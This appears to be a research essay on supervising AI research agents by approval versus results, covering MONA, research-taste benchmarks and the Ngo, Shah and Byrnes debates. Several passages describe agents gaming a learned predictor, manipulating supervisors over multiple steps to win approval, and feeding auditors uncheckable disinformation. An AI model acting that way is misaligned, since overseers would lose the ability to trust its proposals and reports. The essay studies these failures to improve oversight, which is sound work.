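For comparison with the trained model, 25 language-processing researchers judged 45 of the harder pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), compared with 29 (64.4%) for the model. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen using the correct answers, raised the human score to 27 (60%). With so few pairs, the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 77%. The researchers also agreed very little with each other. Each one sided with the majority 75%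 of the time, but five people flipping coins would do so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

#### Checks against memorised results

A model may do well on published research because it has already read the results. In Wen and colleagues' test, every pair included at least one method published after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search tool returned only earlier papers. A model could still rely on giveaways, such as picking the newer method because new methods usually win in the papers that introduce them. But the trained model was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older method had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea made little difference.

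Wen and colleagues also had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible giveaways, such as more complicated mathematics. Across the 289 they tested, the trained model's accuracy averaged 81% when the giveaway pointed to the winner and 69% when it pointed to the loser. So the model relies partly on some surface features, or on something correlated with them, but does not depend on any one of them.

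The strictest check used 35 ideas that nobody had put online. An AI agent produced about half of them and researchers produced the rest. Other researchers then spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. With ties removed, the trained model correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat the existing method in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Always predicting a win for the existing method would also score well if most of the new ideas failed. The result is encouraging, but the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

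#### Smaller models and other fields

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan trained much smaller models on pairs from public leaderboards. Before training, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored between 20% and 25%, no better than flipping coins under the same two-order rule. After training on about 10,000 pairs, it scored 77.1% on 869 other pairs. GPT-5, without this training, scored 61.1%.

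This test gives less protection against memorised results, because the test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas and Qwen3 may have seen some of the results before Mule and colleagues began. They also tried 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, using papers from 2024 onwards. The same trained model scored 45.7% on these pairs, about the same as GPT-5. The drop could have come from the unfamiliar fields or from the lack of results the model had already seen, and the test changed both at once. The model scored 63.4% on Wen and colleagues' pairs, which also cover several fields.

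These predictors would give little help to an overseer who wants to check their reasons. The most accurate ones give only a verdict. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own explanations, so that it would write one before each verdict, it scored 48%. Mule and colleagues got a version of Qwen3 to write coherent explanations, but this lowered its accuracy by about six percentage points. Another version stopped writing explanations halfway through training but still received the reward for correct formatting. After the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences. A third version wrote that one idea was better because it was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

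### Matching researchers' preferences

For most proposals, nobody has results from the alternative, so in *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues used researchers' preferences as the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety proposals, three for each of 45 motivating questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four people read each proposal, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. This let Baig and colleagues check whether a researcher's preference matched those of the two people in the other pair.

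Before discussion, preferences matched 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise this figure, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion, and there were only 65 of these. Without discussion, agreement on preferences held with strong confidence was no higher than 59%. Similarly, discussion in grant panels increases agreement within a panel but not between panels.

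To build the test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence about both. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. In 74 of the pairs, the two proposals answered different motivating questions, so often no other researcher had scored both. To estimate human performance, they therefore took one score for each proposal from the researchers in the other discussion pair and checked which was higher. The result matched the confident researcher's preference 77% of the time. They also report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

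The researchers spent only ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes to score all 15 and another 60 to discuss them. In 17% of the disagreements, somebody had misread the proposal, which more time might have prevented. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. In a further 21%, researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, which more reading time would not resolve.

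#### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored between 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average, so the ranking is weak evidence that Fable 5 has skill. The effect of extra reasoning is better evidence. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats. The models judged alone, whereas the human figure was measured after a discussion.

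Two biases account for some of the errors. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave one of them by up to 25 percentage points, and the models whose probabilities changed most tended to score lowest. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its motivating question, although both they and the researchers had instructions not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied on how well the proposals answered it.

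Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions but 60% overall, so it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, where both options addressed the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the result matters because choosing between rival answers to one question is a large part of a research supervisor's job.

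Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models and not others. Models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, and this might improve their scores without improving their judgement.

Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. But the small number of pairs makes it hard to compare individual models.

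A model could score low on this test because its judgement is poor, or because its judgement is good but differs from that of ten people who had ten minutes per proposal. A model with a perfect score would quickly reproduce those people's preferences for an overseer. That would help if human judgement is good but slow, and much less if human judgement is weak, as the experts' score of 48.9% on Wen and colleagues' pairs suggests.

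### Reviewers' scores, citations and awards

A third group of tests uses what people record after the research is done. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and kept 1,099 whose reviewers broadly agreed on whether the methods were sound. A language model turned each paper back into a proposal by extracting the hypothesis and planned experiments and leaving out the results. Twelve models then judged whether the experiments could properly test the hypothesis.

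With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74% of the unsound ones. Since 58% of the proposals were sound, keeping only the approved ones would raise that share to about 63%. If one proposal in ten were sound, as might be true of ideas an agent produces in bulk, the same filter would raise the share from 10% to 12%.

Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject anything that was not clearly strong. The models approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but they rejected 64% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. An overseer can therefore make a model stricter by changing the prompt, but this does little to help it tell sound proposals from unsound ones.

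The ICLR reviewers had read the complete papers, and good results may have made the methods look better. To check this, 12 machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. The researchers agreed with the ICLR reviewers on about 80% of these 327 proposals. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model with the ordinary prompt, matched the reviewers on 67%, and rejecting everything would have matched them on 64%. The plans therefore contained information about soundness that people could use and the models mostly missed.

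Memorised reviews do not seem to explain the models' optimism. When Ho and colleagues used only papers from 2026 and models whose training data ended earlier, the false approval rate was 77%, close to the rate for the full set. Hiding the names of methods changed the results by about one percentage point. Models can recognise severe faults, however. When the researchers altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Like human reviewers, models seem more useful for screening out obvious failures than for choosing among plausible plans.

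*TastyBench* tests how well models can predict, from summaries, which of two papers will gather citations faster, a measure called citation velocity. The leading models were "quite bad" at this, but the researchers suspect that the measure itself is flawed. A model could do well by favouring popular topics over highly novel work, which often gathers citations late.

*Proof of Time*, another benchmark, tests how well models predict later citations, awards and benchmark results. The research that does best on one of these measures may not do best on another. An award reflects a committee's opinion, citations depend on what other researchers are working on, and benchmark results show which method performed better on a particular task. A model that predicts one of them well may be useless for predicting the others, so an overseer would need to see a separate score for each.

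### Choosing a method and choosing a question

Wen et al. and Mule et al. give the model a goal and the benchmarks that measure it. An overseer who chooses a research direction also has to decide whether the goal is worth pursuing and whether the benchmarks measure it well. Recent tests suggest that models are much better at tasks where the goal and benchmarks are given than at making these decisions.

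*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and measures only the last two. The model receives one of eight fixed problems in AI research and designs experiments for it. A separate coding agent runs them and reports back, so the score doesn't depend on the model's own coding. A model that matches the best human expert's score with half as much computing is rated as having twice the expert's experimental taste. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 times the expert's level (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per run. The leading models' figure has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

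Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Anthropic's automated researchers also did well at reducing failures that people had chosen for them and that public benchmarks already measured.

Even the best possible predictor of winners can choose the less valuable direction. Suppose somebody ran direction A (a 10% chance of a result worth 100) and direction B (a 60% chance of a result worth 10) many times, recorded which did better each time and, like Wen and colleagues, dropped the ties. B would win 84% of the remaining comparisons. A predictor trained on those records would learn to choose B and be right 84% of the time, although A is worth more on average.

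A predictor trained on the value of each result would correctly prefer A. But to create its training data, someone would have to judge that A's result is worth 100 and B's 10. That judgment depends on how much the two questions matter, and none of the tests based on experimental results measures whether a model can make it.

### Using a predictor as a reward

Wen et al. and Mule et al. both suggest using their predictors as a reward signal for models that generate ideas. Neither team tried this, and Mule et al. say they have not yet done enough experiments to show how useful their predictor would be even for drawing up a shortlist.

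Shortlisting does not need a very accurate predictor. Suppose the value of proposals and the predictor's errors both follow bell curves. If predicted and actual value have a correlation of ρ, the predictor will correctly rank two random proposals with a probability of

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

The table shows how much an overseer would gain by asking for 100 proposals and running the one predicted to do best. The last column gives the chosen proposal's average value, in standard deviations above the average proposal.

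| Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation with actual value | Average value of the top-rated proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.8 |
| 64% | 0.43 | 1.1 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1 | 2.5 |

A predictor that is right only 60% of the time would therefore give the overseer almost a third of the gain from perfect foresight. This calculation assumes that research payoffs follow a bell curve, but real research has more rare, very large successes than that, and the predictor might miss those. It also assumes that the proposals' writers were not trying to appeal to the predictor.

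Training an agent on the predictions breaks that last assumption. Suppose 20% of an agent's proposals would work, and the predictor approves 77% of those and 23% of the rest. It approves about 34% of all proposals, and 46% of the approved ones work. Then suppose the agent finds a style of proposal that the predictor always approves but that works only 5% of the time. Rewarding approval would train the agent to use that style every time. The approval rate would rise from 34% to 100%, while the share of proposals that work would fall from 20% to 5%.

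Wen and colleagues' results suggest what such a style might be. Their trained model tended to pick more complex and more specialised ideas, and its accuracy fell to about 61% when the losing idea had the favoured feature. This bias is mild in ordinary use, but an agent rewarded for every approval would have a reason to make all its proposals complex and specialised, whether or not that improved them.

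MONA's short horizon would not prevent this, because writing an appealing proposal takes a single step. An overseer could either use the predictor only to draw up shortlists, or regularly carry out some of the agent's recent proposals and retrain the predictor on the results. The second option would mean waiting for results again, but only for a sample of the proposals.

### A test of useful taste

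A convincing test would use proposals that address different questions, since the tests based on experimental results leave out the choice between questions. Models and human reviewers would predict the value of each proposal before work began. As in the trial suggested for grant panels, people would then carry out proposals chosen at random, and judges who had not seen the predictions would assess the value of the results. A model would be useful for choosing research if the proposals it rated highest turned out to be more valuable than those the reviewers rated highest and more valuable than a random selection.

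If the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.31 with the projects' actual value, which corresponds to picking the better of two projects 60% of the time, about 80 projects would be enough to show that it did better than chance. If each project took 103 hours, as the unpublished ideas did in Wen and colleagues' study, one person would need about four years to complete them, and a team of eight would need about six months. Showing that the model was better than human reviewers would take several hundred projects, perhaps close to a thousand, if the reviewers' correlation were 0.19, as the NIH data imply for grant panels.

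The organisers could also test whether the predictor works as a reward for training. They would train one agent to raise its proposals' predicted scores, leave a copy untrained, and carry out proposals from both without telling the judges which agent wrote each one. If the trained agent's proposals got higher predictions but produced no better research, the agent would have learned to exploit the predictor's errors.

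AI agents could carry out many of the projects themselves in fields where experiments are quick. For directions that take ten years, people would have stopped using the model long before the results showed how well it had chosen.

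## Whether approval in advance rules out the best directions

Human reviewers and AI models are both better at rejecting poor proposals than at ranking good ones. If the most valuable directions tend to look strange beforehand, an overseer who must approve directions in advance will reject some of them. An overseer who waits for results can keep them, but will also reward work that only appears to have succeeded. This tradeoff is the main point of dispute over whether to judge directions by the reasons for them or by their results.

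### Ngo and Shah on who makes the prediction

In July 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued against training agents on approval alone, and Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, defended the idea. Ngo's example was an agent that sends an email. Under approval, the supervisor has to decide immediately whether sending it was a good idea. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the supervisor can give a reward of 0 and wait for the reply. If the reply is good, the supervisor rewards the agent, and the training algorithm passes the credit back to the email. The supervisor only has to recognise a good outcome, not foresee how the agent will reach it.

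Ngo also claimed that any approval useful enough to train a competent agent is really a predicted outcome. The supervisor looks at an action, predicts what will follow and judges how good that would be. For any approval function M(s, a), Ngo showed that some reward function would lead a far-sighted agent to behave in the same way:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is the approval of the best action available there. For direction A with its pilot year, and with γ set to 1, the overseer's approval is 10 for starting, 18 for continuing after a good pilot and 2 for continuing after a bad one. If the pilot goes well, the formula gives rewards of 10 − 18 = −8 for starting and 18 for continuing, which add up to 10. If it goes badly, the rewards are 10 − 2 = 8 and then 2, which also add up to 10. A far-sighted agent trained on these rewards would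 therefore value A at 10, as the overseer did.

Shah agreed that short-sighted training need not produce an agent that thinks short-sightedly. But like Christiano, Shah thought that somebody has to predict the long-term effects, and did not trust the agent to do it. Shah's main argument was that a small error in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while a small error in approval probably won't. In one boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for points learned to drive in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race, but a person judging each action would not have approved of the circling.

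Ngo replied that a supervisor who notices bad behaviour can penalise it under either method. Vague approval might avoid errors about the distant future, but it would be useless for detailed work. To approve the parts of a rocket months before launch, a supervisor must foresee which nuts and bolts it will need. Ngo doubted that anyone could predict in that much detail without also predicting the effects of a manipulation the agent had planned. In the interview with Filan, Lindner accepted that a manipulative agent could be optimal under MONA. He thought training was unlikely to produce one, because it would reward the early steps of the manipulation only if they already looked good.

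Shah also suggested a compromise in which the supervisor watches the agent finish, then approves or disapproves of each action separately. This removes much of the handicap, but Ngo pointed out that it restores the incentive to manipulate. If an agent's first ten actions trick the supervisor into thinking the result is wonderful, the supervisor will approve all ten. Shah accepted that a supervisor who fears manipulation over some number of actions should not wait that long before judging. MONA's loan experiment later supported Ngo's point, since hacking returned when approval depended on results.

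The two disagreed less about research than it may seem. Ngo accepted that feedback on plans lasting years or decades must include predictions, and said that the objections apply less to agents that only propose ideas, such as scientific theories. The dispute therefore matters most when results arrive within weeks or months, so that an overseer could wait for them but might be deceived.

They never settled whether people can approve actions without predicting consequences. Shah thought people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb. Researchers have such rules, such as starting with the assumption that is easiest to check, and can apply them without forecasting a discovery. But the rules come from past research, so they are least reliable for the unfamiliar directions that approval is most likely to miss.

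### What an auditor cannot see

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, accepts that approval avoids reinforcing an agent for gaining power in the real world. But he doubts that a capable AI trained this way could get anything significant done, because it would care only about how its next step would look to an auditor, not about whether its project succeeded. Byrnes compares it to an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and the boss will then judge the email.

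In his main example, an AI designing an airplane proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. The question may be excellent, but the auditor can't tell without knowing a lot about the design, aerospace engineering and metallurgy. Suppose the AI has noticed an unusual load on these bolts and thinks there is a 2% chance that they are unsuitable. If they are, finding out later would waste 1,000 hours of work. Asking now takes one hour, so the email saves 0.02 × 1,000 − 1 = 19 hours on average. An auditor who knows only that suppliers rarely make mistakes might put the chance at 0.05%. The email then appears to waste half an hour on average, so the auditor rejects it.

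The AI could explain about the load, but the auditor would have to examine the design to know whether that explanation was true. Byrnes expects such explanations to become more elaborate and eventually manipulative, and to include outright disinformation where auditors cannot check them. A thorough enough audit would solve this, but it might mean redoing much of the project.

Byrnes adds that the auditor must pick out the one useful step among 1,000 or 1,000,000 that look similar, not just confirm that a proposal is reasonable, because the agent will propose whatever scores best. Suppose the useful step is better than the others by three times the typical size of the auditor's errors, which follow a bell curve. The auditor would score it above a single useless step 98% of the time. Among 1,000 proposals, it would score highest only 41% of the time, and among a million, less than 4%.

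This calculation makes approval look worse than it is because it assumes that the agent considers every useless step as seriously as the useful one. A model trained on a lot of engineering text can already predict what engineers tend to ask suppliers. Rewarding results would not easily teach the agent to ask the bolt question either. The answer would change something only 2% of the time, and even then the email would be one of thousands of steps that led to a working airplane.

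Byrnes's argument is stronger for actions taken to learn something. In another example, an AI says it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit for laser pulses and proposes buying the official safety standard for $225. The purchase is worthwhile only if the AI is actually unsure. The auditor can consider whether a person would be unsure, but the AI may have learned the answer earlier in the project, or may have missed something the auditor finds obvious. Training on the auditor's score would reward the AI for claiming uncertainty in whatever way sounded most convincing. The AI would learn to propose studies that address the auditor's doubts instead of its own.

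A research overseer could make this mistake with almost any pilot study. But Anthropic's automated researchers ran small tests before full experiments without being rewarded for it, so an agent may already have good research habits when approval training begins. It is not known whether those habits would survive long training on an auditor's scores. Byrnes expects the handicap to be severe only for future systems that are much better at working things out, and he worries that there may be good answers to his objections.

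### Making the overseer stronger than the agent

Shah answered that the overseer can be a person aided by AI agents. In *amplification*, a person judges an action with the help of many copies of the current agent, each working on part of the question. The next agent learns from that judgement, and copies of it then help the person judge its successor. In *debate*, two agents argue for different actions and a person decides between them. Shah described each agent's overseer as the person and the other agent together.

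With either method, the agent could still learn strategies that no person would have thought of, as long as the assisted overseer could see their value. The bolt question might be approved. A helper that had read the whole design could confirm the unusual load, or an opponent could point out that the supplier's data sheet already lists the temperature.

This relies on the assisted overseer knowing more than the agent. Amplification needs questions that people can split into parts, and what to try next is among the hardest questions to split. Debate needs a judge who can tell a true argument from a false one after hearing both sides. In both cases, at least one helper must have the project's context and report what it knows. If the helpers are copies of one model, they may also share a blind spot.

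Shah conceded that if the agent is more capable than its overseer, approval may be no better than ordinary reinforcement learning at producing an agent that does what people want. Ngo considered amplification important but saw no reason to use it only for approval. An overseer with many helpers could also use them to evaluate results, and Ngo expected debates about actions to work much better if the judge could refer to later outcomes.

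### Move 37

The usual example of a choice that approval would have prevented is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The program's 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, according to Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of the move being played at 1 in 10,000.

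People may approve a move that almost none of them would play. Lee Sedol won the fourth game with a move as unlikely as move 37. Filan, who follows computer Go, points out that Lee thought hard about move 37 when he returned to the board, rather than dismissing it. The commentators called it unusual and seemed to partly understand it. Filan guesses that a strong amateur would have given it a low value, while a top professional might have given it a high one. He thinks some of the openings discovered by later programs are better examples of moves whose value is hard to see, because experts had to look about ten moves ahead to see why they worked. But a typical game has around 200 moves, so even ten moves is a small part of a game.

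Farquhar and colleagues give move 37 as an example of what MONA might miss, but they point out that the move was good because Go's reward, winning the game, is perfectly specified. Where the reward might be wrong, a baffling strategy could be a brilliant discovery or a way of exploiting the error, and people may be unable to tell which.

Filan suggested training a Go program using a strong amateur's judgement as the approval, then seeing how far it could surpass that amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected that such a program might reach a significantly superhuman level while still missing some exceptional moves. Because the final reward in Go is perfect, the experiment would measure how much approval reduces performance, but not how well it prevents a program from exploiting a faulty reward.

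### Proofs found in unexpected places

New evidence came from mathematics in May 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that the counterexample used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. The tools were familiar. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says experts had probably made limited progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

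An expert's belief about whether a conjecture is true directly affects which research they approve. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 90% chance that a conjecture is true, and that a year's work would find a proof 20% of the time if it is true and a counterexample 20% of the time if it is false. The expert would give the search for a proof an 18% chance of success and the search for a counterexample 2%. If the two results would be equally valuable, the expert would favour the search for a proof nine to one, even if the conjecture is in fact false and that search cannot succeed.

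Later results were similar. One AI-assisted proof showed that an object exists that an influential 1996 paper had said could not, and Quanta Magazine suggests that the paper was one reason people had struggled to find it. In August, OpenAI announced more results in mathematics and computer science. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* lists among them the disproof of a longstanding conjecture by Alain Connes and the first construction of a non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that nobody had been sure existed. The computer scientist Henry Yuen was amazed that the group was simple and easy to describe. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026), he was also struck by a proof, made without the kind of unproved assumption he had thought necessary, that a central problem about lattices is hard even to approximate.

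If a proof checker can verify the result, an overseer may not need to approve the direction in advance. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checkers. People still could not follow the argument, which would fill about 60,000 pages according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). An overseer who insisted on understanding each step before approving it would not have obtained this proof.

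These successes show that valuable directions can run against expert opinion, but not how often approval would have blocked them, because nobody asked experts beforehand to rate the directions that worked. An expert who agreed with Erdős might still have let a model spend a few days looking for a counterexample. A person also helped choose the direction in the Riemann case. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search himself, moving from a simpler setting to one where he thought two ideas could be combined. He says Claude contributed an essential suggestion near the end.

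A checker also establishes only that a statement is true. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight. If an overseer funds mathematics for the understanding it brings, a 60,000-page proof is not yet the result they wanted, and they need experts to judge whether people have gained that understanding. The understanding can come after the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have already unpacked an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement.

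### An experiment with human forecasters

The closest direct comparison of the two kinds of supervision was an experiment on people. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to three kinds of accountability during a ten-month tournament. They forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All three groups received the same training and learned the outcomes.

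The researchers judged one group only on accuracy, a second only on process, and a third on both, weighted equally. Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from other trained forecasters' ratings of people's written reasons. The table shows the error of each group's average forecast, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, and how often reading a member's reasons led another forecaster to change a forecast.

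| Judged on | Average error | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Results | 0.277 | 8.2% |

On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always gave a 59% chance to what actually happened would have an error of 0.330, and one who always gave it 63% would have an error of 0.277. The difference is modest, but it grew over time. On the early questions, individual forecasters judged on process were about as accurate as those judged on results, but they were less accurate on later ones. Those judged on both were about as accurate as those judged on results alone.

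The process group's reasons were more persuasive, but when readers changed their minds, those reasons did not improve their forecasts by more. Still, 85% of the changes moved forecasts in the right direction. In all three groups, people who reported using the recommended methods more were more accurate. Yet rewarding good process led to worse forecasts than rewarding accuracy, which is a warning for anyone who wants to train agents on how good their reasons seem.

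The tournament was well suited to learning from results. Forecasters faced more than 130 questions with clear answers, and those judged on accuracy received new scores about three times a month, while process scores came monthly. The events happened regardless of the forecasts, so forecasters could learn from bad forecasts as easily as from good ones, whereas a research overseer learns nothing about the directions they reject. The forecasters also couldn't tamper with the events that determined their scores, which is the danger MONA is meant to prevent. Chang and colleagues leave open whether their finding would hold where people have fewer chances to learn from feedback. The finding supports combining approval with results when results are frequent and hard to fake.

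### When losing the best directions is acceptable

Suppose an overseer doesn't understand ten proposals. One would produce a result worth 100, and the other nine would each waste resources worth 5. Refusing all ten yields nothing, while funding them all yields 100 − 45 = 55. If each bad direction also did damage worth 45 before anyone noticed, funding them all would yield 100 − 9 × 50 = −350. The overseer should then refuse them all, even though this loses a breakthrough.

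Funding all the projects helps more if people can tell which one succeeded. If they can't, they may build on the wrong result, and a training method that rewards results will reinforce whichever project looked best. How approval should be used therefore depends on how hard the final result is to check and whether a bad direction does harm before anyone notices.

| Final result | Harm before anyone notices | Example | Use of approval |
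|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to check | Unlikely | Searching for a formal proof | Approve the question and the budget, then let the checker decide |
| Cheap to check | Likely | Finding security flaws by attacking a live computer system | Let results decide in an isolated copy, but require approval for anything that touches the live system |
| Hard to check | Unlikely | Small grants for basic science | Reject clear errors, but fund some proposals that reviewers find strange |
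| Hard to check | Likely | Choosing the safety tests that decide whether a company releases a powerful AI system | Require approval at each step and accept the loss of some good directions |

The strongest evidence against approval in advance comes from Go and formal mathematics, which belong to the first row. Much of the case for approval concerns the last row, where nobody can safely collect comparable evidence.

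Many projects move between rows. An agent could explore freely in a simulator, where mistakes are harmless, and need approval only before a trial on patients. The overseer should not assume that a direction is harmless just because its first experiment is. A series of small projects can also do harm by using up the time in which somebody could have developed a better safety test.

### An experiment on research itself

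A fairer test would use research tasks quick enough for people to try every option. Anthropic's automated researchers worked on problems of this kind, where testing a method took about half an hour. At each decision, an agent would propose eight directions, and overseers would rate them before any were tried. Copies of a standard agent would then pursue each direction for ten experiments. The organisers would repeat each run once to reduce the role of luck, then judge the results on a careful hidden evaluation.

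These ratings would show how often approval rejects the best direction. If the ratings were no better than chance, the best of the eight directions would be rated in the lower half 50% of the time. About 400 decisions would be enough to estimate the true rate to within five percentage points. At half an hour per experiment, the 400 decisions would take 400 × 8 × 10 × 2 × 0.5 = 32,000 hours of computing, which is feasible for a large AI laboratory. The organisers should also report how much value the overseers lost, since rejecting the best direction matters little if the second best is nearly as good.

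The organisers would then train three copies of one model to choose directions. The first would learn from the overseers' approval, the second from a visible score after the ten experiments, and the third from the visible score of a short pilot plus approval of everything after it. All three would get equal computing and human time. The visible score should contain some flaws that an agent could exploit over several steps, because a perfect score would favour training on results, as it does in Go. The organisers would then use the hidden evaluation to compare the agents on new problems.

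A model trained on the overseers' ratings would have to supply most of the approval. Heath proposes a simpler version of this test, in which the agent trains with learned approval in the box-pushing task for the original million steps, to see whether it regains its ability, stays ineffective or starts hacking again.

The organisers could vary the conditions the two sides disagree about. To test Ngo's claim, they could show some overseers the first few experiments before asking for approval, then see whether the agents learned to make early results misleading. To test Byrnes's objection, they could give some overseers the full history of the project and others only the latest proposal. Other overseers could have AI helpers or watch a debate, to see whether they then approve good directions that unaided people reject. The organisers could also delay the visible scores until the agent had made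 one, ten or fifty further decisions. If training on results lost its advantage as the delay grew, they could estimate how late results would have to be before approval became the better choice.
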